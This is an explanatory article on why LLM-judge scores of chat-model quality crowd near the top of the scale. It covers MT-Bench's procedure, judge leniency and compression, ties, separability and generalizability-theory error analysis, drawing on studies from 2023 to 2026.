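# Ceiling effects in LLM-judge scores of chat model quality

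## How a chat answer gets a score out of ten

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the answers of other models. Developers of chat models use LLM judges to estimate how well a model answers everyday requests, often by having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the top of the scale that differences in quality are hard to measure. If a judge already gives one chat model mostly nines and tens, a better model has little room to score higher, so the improvement may barely show.

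Much of the interest in such scores comes from a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the chat model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Some of the labels can be automated. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes labelling pairs both by hand and automatically, against criteria such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness.

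Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that users strongly preferred chat models to the base models they were trained from, yet standard tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, did not effectively distinguish them. The qualities users liked showed up in open-ended answers, which are hard to score by rule. For example, a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no answer key. Programs such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are little help because two good posts may have few words in common.

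People can grade the answers, but this is slow and costs money. Zheng and colleagues paid their 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, 20 dollars for every 20 questions. They then tried GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, as a substitute. They counted the answer it marked higher as the winner and compared the results with the human votes. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 60% and 63%. GPT-4 could therefore replace one labeller about as well as another labeller could, though neither was very consistent when two answers were close in quality.

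### The MT-Bench procedure

MT-Bench, the benchmark from the same paper, consists of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, STEM knowledge, and humanities and social science. Every question has two turns, a request and a follow-up. One writing item asks for the Hawaii blog post and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. One maths item gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for the x at which f(x) = 0. (The first answer is 0, so 2 is also the answer to the follow-up.)

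The model under test answers the first turn, receives the follow-up and answers again. Each answer then goes to the judge inside a fixed prompt. The paper's appendix prints the default prompt for single-answer grading, in which the judge receives only one answer. It first tells the judge to be impartial and to consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of the response. The judge must write a short explanation and then give a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, a format the prompt illustrates with the number 5. The question and the answer come below these instructions. The prompt does not describe what a 6 or a 9 looks like.

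This prompt changes for second turns and for questions with a checkable answer. For a second turn, it contains the whole conversation and tells the judge to focus on the reply to the second question. For maths and coding, it adds a reference solution and replaces the six criteria with correctness and helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem on its own and still endorse a wrong answer to it. In a trial on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reproduces the four prompts (first and second turn, each with and without a reference) for a speech version of the test, with GPT-4-0613 as judge.

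The MT-Bench score is the average of 160 marks, one for each of the two turns in 80 questions. Raising one mark by a point raises the score by 1/160, or about 0.006. The lowest possible score is 1, so the scale spans nine points.

### Scores in 2023 and since

In 2023, the scores GPT-4 gave as judge covered most of the ten-point range. LLaMA-13B, a Meta base model not tuned for conversation, scored 2.61. Vicuna-13B, which the researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, scored 6.39. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B only 52.1, so the new scale measured a difference that the exam questions mostly did not.

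*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from LMSYS, the group that runs the benchmark, extended the exercise to 28 tuned models and concluded that MT-Bench clearly distinguished chatbots of different ability. The follow-up questions helped separate the models, as Vicuna-7B's score fell from 6.69 on first turns to 5.30 on second turns, while GPT-4's stayed level at 8.96 and 9.03.

The scale therefore worked well for the models of its day, although the best of them was already about one point below the maximum. GPT-4 scored 8.99, or about 1,440 marks out of a possible 1,600, and it had graded its own answers.

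Developers kept reporting MT-Bench scores in their technical reports, and during 2024 the large models scored around 9. In the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), five of them scored between 8.61 and 9.12. Five months later, the Qwen team reported 9.35 for Qwen2.5-72B and 9.08 for Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The passage introducing these later scores cites the 2023 paper but does not specify the judge version.

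Scores are hard to compare across papers unless the judge's version is given. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) tested this directly in an appendix by keeping one model's answers fixed and changing only the judge. GPT-4 gave those answers an average of 3.36, and GPT-4 Turbo gave them 2.48. Some later papers do identify the version, such as *RLBFF* (2025), which used GPT-4-0125-preview, a release of GPT-4 Turbo, with human-verified reference answers.

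Newer judges appear in two sources from 2026. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench and then grade all the answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models for Japanese and English, gives scores from a date-stamped version of GPT-5.4, averaged over three runs. The table shows some of the English scores.

| Source | Judge | MT-Bench scores |
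|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | version not given with the scores | Qwen2.5-7B 8.75; Llama-3.1-405B 9.08; Qwen2-72B 9.12; Qwen2.5-72B 9.35 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B 5.99; Llama-3.3-70B 7.26; GPT-5.2 8.49; Gemini 3 Flash 8.68 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen2.5-7B 7.16; Llama-3.3-70B 8.58; GPT-5.2 9.71; Gemini 3 Flash 9.88 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 | GPT-4o 7.69; gpt-oss-20b 7.85; llm-jp-4-32b 7.86; GPT-5.4 8.89 (the last three at medium reasoning effort) |

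Qwen2.5-7B scores 8.75 out of ten in its developers' report, while the five judges in the *CyclicJudge* experiment gave it scores from 5.99 to 8.39. Some of the gap from the developers' figure may be due to newly generated answers, but all five judges graded the same answers, so the differences among their scores come from the judges. GPT-4o, judged by GPT-5.4, scores lower than GPT-3.5 did in 2023 when judged by GPT-4, though that doesn't make GPT-4o the weaker model. Judges differ in leniency, the tendency to give higher marks than a human or other reference standard would, and more lenient judges leave less room at the top of the scale. Gemini 3 Flash gives itself 9.88, which leaves almost none. GPT-5.4 gives itself 8.89, almost exactly the score GPT-4 gave itself three years earlier.

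### Ordered categories and the top of the scale

An LLM judge's marks are closer to answers on a questionnaire than to measurements like lengths or weights, although averaging treats them as measurements. Survey researchers call a set of ordered categories, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", a Likert-type scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. The categories have an order, but the spacing between neighbouring ones is unknown. A 9 ranks above an 8, and an 8 above a 7, but a reader cannot tell from the marks whether the two steps are equal improvements. The researchers who swapped GPT-4 for GPT-4 Turbo made the related complaint that there is no objective way to choose between a 3 and a 4, and that the choice depends on the grader's values.

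Because the steps between scores may not represent equal improvements, two models with the same average can differ in quality. If one model earns 9 and 9 on two answers and another earns 10 and 8, both average 9. But if the step from 9 to 10 represents a bigger improvement than the step from 8 to 9, the second model did better. Zhu and colleagues describe judge scores as "bounded ordinal variables" and concede that their statistical model, which treats the scores as continuous and unbounded, can produce artefacts near the ends of the scale. They defend it as a reasonable approximation because the scores in their data cover a small part of the range. That defence seems weaker for a model with an average of 9.88, whose scores can vary only downward.

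The upper limit on a score produces a ceiling effect, and the clearest cases come from testing people. A teacher might give a class the same twenty easy sums in September and June. A pupil who got 8 right in September has plenty of room to show a year's progress, but one who got 19 right can gain only one mark, however much she has learned since, and may finish level with classmates who know far less. The test is still fair and accurate, but it has too few questions she might get wrong to measure her progress.

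MT-Bench scores are capped at 10, so no model can beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 8.99 by more than 1.01 points, whereas Vicuna-13B beat LLaMA-13B by 3.78. This makes small gains near the top hard to interpret. Between Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, the MT-Bench score rose by 0.23, while accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 69.0 to 83.1. This makes it reasonable to suspect that the chat answers improved more than the score shows, but it doesn't prove it, because skill at maths and the general quality of chat answers are different things.

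Zheng and colleagues warned that single-answer grading may miss subtle differences between particular pairs of models, and that its absolute marks would probably fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts (which of two answers is better) if the judge model changed. GPT-4 also produced more ties with single-answer marks than when it compared two answers directly. They still used single-answer grading for MT-Bench because it is simple and the amount of grading grows slowly as models are added. Grading 28 models takes 28 rounds, while comparing every pair would take 378 comparisons.

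The June 2023 leaderboard ranked Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in opposite orders on two measures. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, Claude-v1 led by 48 points in Elo rating, a single number calculated from wins and losses. That lead corresponds to winning about 57% of direct contests. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 was ahead by 0.04, with 7.94 to Claude-v1's 7.90. Arena users ask their own questions, so the two rankings need not agree, and neither is a final authority. Still, both models scored about two points below the maximum, which means that an average of single marks can miss a difference that users notice even when scores are well below the ceiling.

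## Why judge scores gather near the top

An average score of 9 out of 10 may mean that the answers are good. It may also come from leniency, where the judge scores most answers higher than people would, or from compression, where the judge uses a narrower range of scores than the differences in quality warrant. A histogram can look much the same in all three cases, with most scores at 8, 9 or 10. If the answers are good, the questions have become too easy for the models. Leniency and compression are faults in the judge, and they can hide differences between models that the questions did bring out.

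Suppose careful human markers give four answers 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale that stops at 10. A lenient judge that adds two points to each mark, up to that limit, gives 5, 7, 9 and 10. A compressing judge that halves each mark's distance from 9 gives 6, 7, 8 and 9. The two judges' averages are similar, 7.75 and 7.5, against 6 for the human markers. Subtracting two points from the lenient judge's marks recovers every human mark except the highest, but subtracting a constant from the compressing judge's marks does not restore the gaps between answers, which are half their original size.

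If h is the human mark, the judge's mark is roughly a + bh, before it is rounded and limited to the scale. The lenient judge has a = 2 and b = 1, and the compressing judge has a = 4.5 and b = 0.5. A value of b below 1 means compression. Leniency is the average difference between the judge's marks and the human ones, so it depends on a, b and which answers are in the set. Compression need not raise the average mark. A judge with a = 2.5 and b = 0.5 gives the same four answers 4, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5.5, slightly below the human average.

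Researchers cannot work out a or b from the judge's marks alone. They also need human marks for the same answers, or answers that they already know to be wrong or inferior. They can compare marks from several judges to see whether leniency varies, but they need a human standard to tell which judge is right.

### Marking one answer at a time

In single-answer grading, the judge sees only one answer, and the MT-Bench prompt doesn't describe what each mark means, so the judge has to supply its own standard. A fluent reply that stays on topic has few obvious faults when read alone. Its weakness may be that it lacks something a better reply would have included, such as an example or a warning, and the judge can easily overlook the omission. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) explain the high marks in their data by saying that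 most responses seem strong in isolation when the judge has no reference. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits how single-answer grading works.

A judge that misses errors will also give high marks, because it finds nothing to deduct for. In a 2023 maths test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten questions, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution instead cut them to 3.

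In that test, GPT-4 compared answers rather than scoring them out of ten, so the results do not show how many points a wrong answer gains. Still, a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one is unlikely to mark it down.

Newer judges miss errors too, at least in harder material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four models judged solutions to research-level maths problems, which is not a chat task. As the problems became harder for a model to solve, the gap between the marks it gave to correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had marked above its own average for the problem. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need, 77 contained faulty reasoning, and 35 rested a key claim on a named result without deriving it, with some solutions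 having more than one fault. The researchers picked cases that their own alternative method had scored low, so the proportions may not hold for wrong solutions in general. The cases still suggest that a judge can reward a polished argument without checking the missing steps.

In one experiment, LLM judges overlooked some errors even though they had a description of each one. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had expert native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic grade 302 answers to questions about culture and language by listing the errors in each answer and assigning a penalty to each error. Five LLM judges then used the same lists to decide whether each error was present. When a judge misses an error, it does not apply the penalty, so the answer gets a higher score.

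Four of the five judges scored the answers higher than the experts did, by 2.01% to 6.56% on average, while GPT-5.4 scored them 1.12% lower. The comparison with expert grades is direct evidence of leniency on questions fairly close to ordinary chat, but the effect is small. Only one expert graded each answer, and the researchers did not measure how much experts disagree, so GPT-5.4's slightly lower scores in particular may not mean much. The judges did worst on criteria that called for a native speaker's unstated knowledge, which suggests that they are most lenient when they lack the knowledge a criterion requires.

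### How the marks are distributed

Girrbach and colleagues report the most detailed score distribution for chat-type answers. They sampled 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a public training set that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Twelve judges scored every answer ten times, on a scale of 1 to 5 and again on 1 to 10. On the ten-point scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and rejected answers only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, gave the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8.

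These averages alone do not prove leniency, because a rejected answer lost to one other answer and may still be good. The ties are stronger evidence of a problem with the marks, because the judges often gave both answers in a pair the same mark even though GPT-4 had preferred one. Girrbach and colleagues report how often a judge marked the preferred answer strictly higher and how often it marked that answer at least as high. The difference is the share of ties.

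| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Across all twelve judges, ties made up 43% to 69% of pairs on the five-point scale and 23% to 48% on the ten-point scale. Having too few marks therefore explains only part of the crowding. On the ten-point scale, InternLM2.5 broke about half of its ties, but it scored the rejected answer higher almost as often as the preferred one. It apparently either failed to detect the difference behind GPT-4's preference or weighed it differently. GPT-4 is also a model and will have misjudged some close pairs, so these figures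 measure disagreement between LLM judges, not error against a human standard.

In the maths experiment, the researchers knew which solutions were correct. Each problem had nine solutions by models, four correct and five wrong, and one correct solution by the expert who wrote the problem. The prompt told the judges to check every step and defined the marks, including 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution, 3 or 4 for one with significant errors, and 1 or 2 for one that was largely incorrect. An accurate judge would have given many low marks. The two Qwen3 judges instead gave mostly marks near 10, especially the larger one, Qwen3-235B. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale for the same solutions and prompt.

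Good answers cannot explain the Qwen3 marks, since half of the solutions were wrong. Leniency and compression are hard to separate here because correct solutions deserve marks near 10. When a judge also gives wrong solutions high marks, the marks for both groups end up close together at the top of the scale. The result also shows that describing each mark is not enough to prevent crowding.

The crowded marks still distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones somewhat. Son and colleagues measured how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one, counting each tie as half a win, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-235B reached 69.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 71.4%, a much smaller difference than their histograms suggest. Each judge marked every solution 64 times, and repeated marking can preserve a small preference that a single whole-number mark would lose.

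Scores for document summaries also gather near the top. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge score summaries by five models on a scale of 1 to 10. The models summarized scientific papers, government reports and patents from three public collections. Average overall scores ran from 9.01 to 9.42 on the papers, from 9.00 to 9.34 on the reports and from 9.23 to 9.55 on the patents. The best and worst models were at most 0.412 points apart in any collection. On a separate score for avoiding invented content, no model averaged below 9.972.

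Some of those high marks may be deserved, because modern models seldom invent facts in a straightforward summary. In a test of eight models on a private set of contracts, between 95% and 100% of the checked facts were faithful to the source, and the judge's scores for avoiding invention were almost identical across models. The models differed more in what they left out. The share of details about people, organisations and other entities that a summary preserved ranged from 14% for GPT-4o to 46% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the judge's marks for completeness ranged only from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

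A wider spread on a checklist is not necessarily a better measure of quality, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. The judge scores look compressed by comparison, but the researchers did not check which summaries readers preferred.

The summarisation judge gave lower scores when the task changed to condensing several related documents into 100 words. Overall scores fell from between 9.1 and 9.4 to between 4.2 and 6.8. Fahimi and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the judge mistaking omissions for fabrications. The low scores were therefore no more trustworthy than the high ones, but they do show that the judge was not limited to nines and tens.

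Translation and summarisation can also be used to test how marks respond to better and worse text. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had judges mark gold references (texts written by people as model answers) and real outputs from AI systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Three judges have figures for both.

| Judge | Gold references: average (standard deviation) | System outputs: average (standard deviation) |
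|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 (0.68) | 3.68 (1.41) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 (0.61) | 3.35 (1.03) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 (0.72) | 3.32 (1.18) |

All three judges gave lower and more varied marks to the system outputs than to the gold references. Much of the crowding on the gold references therefore came from the texts themselves, which were good enough to deserve high marks. The comparison does not measure leniency, because it does not compare the judges' marks with human marks for the same texts, and the two collections contain different texts. But it suggests that a narrow histogram is not always the judge's fault. If strong chat models now answer the easier MT-Bench questions about as well as a careful person would, a fair judge should give most of those answers nearly the same high mark.

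### Judges that are harsher than people

LLM judges can mark essays more harshly than people do, which contradicts the idea that they are lenient by nature. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Human markers on essay-correction websites had already scored the same essays. Eleven of the judges gave lower scores than the human markers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 189 points lower. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 30 points higher.

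The pattern was stronger in English. On four sets of student essays, all 11 judges still available gave lower scores than two trained human raters, by 1.1% to 42.3% of the score range. The two human raters in each set differed by 1% or less.

The judges were harsh, but they still compressed the scale. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli warns that regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern. An essay with a very high human score is often a good essay that also had a generous marker, so a second marker would tend to score it lower even without compressing the scale. Very low scores tend to rise for the same reason.

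The English essays allowed a fairer check because each had scores from two people. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's score and compared the judges with the second person, whose random errors were independent of the sorting. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. The compression disappeared on a third set and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, where judges typically exaggerated the difference between weak and strong work. Compression, like leniency, therefore occurs in some kinds of marking but not all.

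Compression can also pull scores towards the middle. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock face and a rater scores it from 0 to 5. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 drawings, about 100 at each score. The models tended to score a 0 as a 1 and a 5 as a 4. GPT-5 still avoided the extremes after seeing 30 scored examples, five for each score.

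Any imperfect marker would underuse the ends of a 0-to-5 scale to some extent, because an error on a 0 can only raise the score and an error on a 5 can only lower it. But an image model trained on clock drawings made errors of similar size and still gave about the right number of 0s and 5s, so the LLMs' tendency to avoid the ends of the scale seems to be an additional effect. A judge with this tendency would give a 9 to a chat answer that deserved a 10, and scores for the best answers would gather just below the maximum.

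FLASK, a benchmark of varied written instructions, is closer to chat than essays or clock drawings are. Girrbach and colleagues report 2,001 human ratings and 2,001 GPT-4 ratings for it, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 was slightly harsher than people, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.81, and its ratings were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.32 compared with 1.10. So when most scores on a chat benchmark are near 9, they need to be compared with human ratings from the same benchmark before anyone can attribute the clustering to leniency.

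### Different judges and newer versions

The choice of judge can shift scores by more than most differences between good models, as the *CyclicJudge* experiment showed for MT-Bench. A similar effect appears in customer support, where models converse and use tools to carry out requests. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five judges assess the same transcripts from 17 models. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of the 500 scenarios with GPT-5.5 as judge and 58.6% with Gemma-4-31B. The same change raised GPT-5-mini's pass rate from 4.0% to 25.0%.

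Pass rates probably exaggerate differences in leniency between judges. A pass required at least 4 out of 5 on two criteria, so a judge that gives a 4 where another gives a 3 can turn a failure into a pass. The ranking changed much less than the rates, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the first three places in that order under every judge. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts on these transcripts, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-5.5 was too strict or Gemma too lenient. It does show that how high a model scores depends partly on the judge, even when the ranking stays the same.

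The wording of the prompt can also shift a judge's scores. In the multilingual experiment by Mehrabi and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B gave human-written reference answers an average of only 2.29 out of 5 with a plain scoring prompt. With other prompts, its scores were in the same range as the other judges' scores, so it is hard to call Gemma lenient or harsh without naming the prompt.

A judge's strictness also changes from one version to the next. On the Portuguese essays, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 raised the average mark by 45 points out of 1,000, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Newer versions were harsher in three of the five pairs that Sunkavalli tested and milder in two, so newer judges are not consistently stricter. The drop in one chat model's MT-Bench score when GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the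 judge is therefore evidence only about those two judges.

A shift of 133 points is 13.3% of the essay scale. The same share of MT-Bench's nine-point span would be 1.2 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4's 2023 score of 8.99 and the maximum. Essay results do not apply directly to chat, but a shift of that size could create or remove a ceiling effect without any change in the models.

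MT-Bench scores in maths and coding also depend on the reference solutions in the judge's prompt. A correct reference helps the judge catch errors, but a wrong one can lead it to penalise correct answers. For example, one question is to find where 4x³ − 9x − 14 equals zero. If the reference gave the answer as 1, a judge that relied on it would mark down the correct answer, 2, and a model could avoid losing those points only by making the same mistake as the reference.

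A few such errors are enough to prevent a perfect score. Suppose the references were wrong for five of the 20 maths and coding questions, on both turns, and the judge gave correct answers a 2 instead of a 10. Ten of the 160 marks would each lose eight points, and a model with flawless answers would average 9.5, although the scale appears to leave another half point for improvement. Correcting the references would raise the scores of models that had answered correctly and lower those of models that had made the same errors as the references. Scores from before and after the correction would therefore not be comparable, even with the same judge.

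## How small a difference the scores can detect

An LLM judge usually gives whole-number marks, so two answers of different quality can get the same one. If that mark is 10, the maximum, even a better answer can't score higher. Suppose a model gets 10 on 128 of the 160 MT-Bench turns and 5 on the other 32. Its average is 9.0, and the one point it could still gain would have to come entirely from the 32 turns marked 5. A newer model could give better answers on the other 128 turns, four-fifths of the benchmark, without raising the score.

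Suppose one model scores 10 on 128 turns and 5 on the other 32, while another scores 9 on every turn. Both average 9.0. If every answer from both models became one mark better by a careful reader's standard, the second model's average would rise to 10. The first model's would rise only to 9.2, because the fives would become sixes but the tens could not go any higher.

A gain of 0.2 is small enough to be confused with noise. If a second run of the judge changed four of the 32 fives to tens, the average would rise by 0.125 even if the answers stayed the same.

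A finer scoring scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of answers tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two of the four answers shared the highest score. Picking the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

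Three of the four answers in that experiment came from Llama-3.3-70B, two of them with identical instructions, so the answers were similar and some ties were justified. But the reference scores supplied with the data tied for only 16.1% of pairs, and GPT-5 itself distinguished many of the tied answers in side-by-side comparisons.

Ties between single answers affect a benchmark average less, because a slightly better model may get a 10 slightly more often. Judges also give the same answer different marks from run to run. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten marks for each answer, the most consistent judges gave their most common mark only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent gave it 40% to 50%. With enough answers, this variation lets an average reflect differences smaller than one mark. It also means two averages can differ by chance, so a reader needs to know how big a gap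 has to be before it counts as evidence.

### Separability

LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and compared it with two existing benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 LC. AlpacaEval 2.0 LC reports how often a model's answers beat a baseline model's, corrected for answer length.

LMSYS measured how well each benchmark could tell models apart by calculating its separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly draw a random sample from a benchmark's results, allowing repeats, and recalculate every model's score. A model's confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its recalculated scores. LMSYS used 20 models, which make 190 pairs.

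| Benchmark | Judgments per model | Separability | Agreement with Chatbot Arena | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 26.1% | 91.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | 800 | 83.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 1,000 | 87.4% | 89.1% | 94.1% |

MT-Bench separated 43 of the 190 pairs and left 147 unresolved. The models did differ, since users' votes on Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% of the same pairs. The agreement column covers only pairs that the votes could separate. A benchmark gets +1 for a pair if it confidently gives the same order as the votes, −1 if it confidently gives the opposite order and 0 if its intervals overlap, and agreement is the average. (The text of the post gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6%, apparently by repeating the separability figure.)

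MT-Bench can have a rank correlation of 91.3% despite these low figures because a rank correlation compares only the order of the same models in two rankings. It is 100% when the orders match exactly, however close or uncertain the scores are. Spearman's correlation, the version LMSYS used, also gives little weight to swaps between neighbours. With 20 models and no tied ranks, it equals 1 − 6D/7,980, where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

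If a benchmark swapped the best model with the second best, the third with the fourth and so on, every model would be one place out, so D would be 20. The correlation would still be 98.5%, even though all ten of those close comparisons were wrong. By the same formula, 91.3% corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 places. The 20 models ranged from Llama-2-70B-chat to GPT-4 Turbo, and getting such a wide range roughly in order is fairly easy. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's needs the close comparisons to be right, but errors in them hardly affect the correlation.

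MT-Bench scores are still informative when their intervals overlap. LMSYS also used each benchmark's scores and their uncertainty to estimate the probability that one model would rank above another on Chatbot Arena. It measured these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. MT-Bench scored 0.09, slightly worse than Arena-Hard's 0.07 but better than AlpacaEval's 0.11. The main problem with MT-Bench's forecasts was underconfidence. AlpacaEval separated far more pairs of models but had a worse Brier score, which suggests that its forecasts sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong order.

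Separability is also a strict standard, because two models can differ significantly and still count as not separated. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the difference is significant at the 5% level once the gap exceeds 2.77 standard errors, but the 95% intervals overlap until it exceeds 3.92.

The ceiling effect probably explains only part of MT-Bench's low figure. Arena-Hard collects about six times as many judgments per model, which alone would make its intervals about 2.5 times narrower. It also uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs. The table shows that MT-Bench gave less usable information about these 20 models than the alternatives did, but not how much of the loss came from scores clustering near 10.

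### Disagreement between judges

Bootstrapping shows how much a score might change with a different sample of prompts, but if one judge marked all the answers, it cannot show how another judge would have scored them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) also accounts for the judge, using generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that researchers usually use to separate a pupil's ability from the habits of the people marking the work.

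In Anand's model, each mark is the sum of an overall average, several effects and noise that changes from run to run. The system (a chat model with a particular set of instructions), the prompt and the judge each have their own effect. Combinations of these also have effects, called interactions. For example, a system may do unusually well on maths prompts, or a judge may give higher marks to one system's style.

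Comparing two systems on the same prompts with the same judges removes some of these effects from the difference in their scores, because a hard prompt or a harsh judge lowers both. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, one model's average fell when GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as judge. If every model's average fell equally, the gaps between them would stay the same. A judge's preference for one system would still affect the gap between that system and the others.

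The *CyclicJudge* scores for MT-Bench show both a difference in leniency between judges and interactions between judge and system. Gemini 3 Flash scored four systems higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, by 1.17 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.22 for GPT-5.2 and 1.20 for Gemini 3 Flash itself. The average gap, about 1.23, is the difference in leniency and doesn't affect the ranking. The deviations from it are interactions mixed with some noise. They are small, but changing the judge from Claude to Gemini still moves Llama up by 0.15 relative to Qwen.

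The interactions between judge and model can be much larger. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge in its Arena-Hard post, Yi-34B-Chat's score doubled from 23.1 to 46.6, and GPT-4-0613's fell from 37.9 to 30.6. The two judges ranked these models in opposite orders, and adding more prompts would probably have strengthened the statistical evidence for each order.

Anand combines the effects that do not cancel into an error variance, which measures how far a system's average is likely to stray from its proper place relative to other systems. Let P be the number of prompts, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge marks each answer:

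error variance = V(sp)/P + V(sj)/J + V(spj)/(P × J) + V(e)/(P × J × R)

V(sp) measures how much the systems' relative strengths change from prompt to prompt, and V(sj) how much they change from judge to judge. V(spj) covers reactions specific to one system, one prompt and one judge, and V(e) is the run-to-run noise. The minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems' average scores that the evaluation can tell from noise at 95% confidence, follows from the total:

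minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 is there because both systems' averages contain error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

More prompts shrink every term except V(sj)/J. Suppose a judge favours bulleted lists and one system uses them in nearly every answer. That system gets a small bonus on nearly every prompt, and the bonus stays in its average score whether there are 80 prompts or 8,000. Adding prompts makes the estimate of this bonus more precise, but reducing the bonus requires adding judges with different preferences.

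The same quantities give reliability, the share of the variation among systems' averages that comes from differences on which judges and prompts broadly agree. If V(s) is the variance of the system effects, reliability is V(s) divided by the sum of V(s) and the error variance. The reliability limit for one judge, however many prompts are used, is V(s)/(V(s) + V(sj)).

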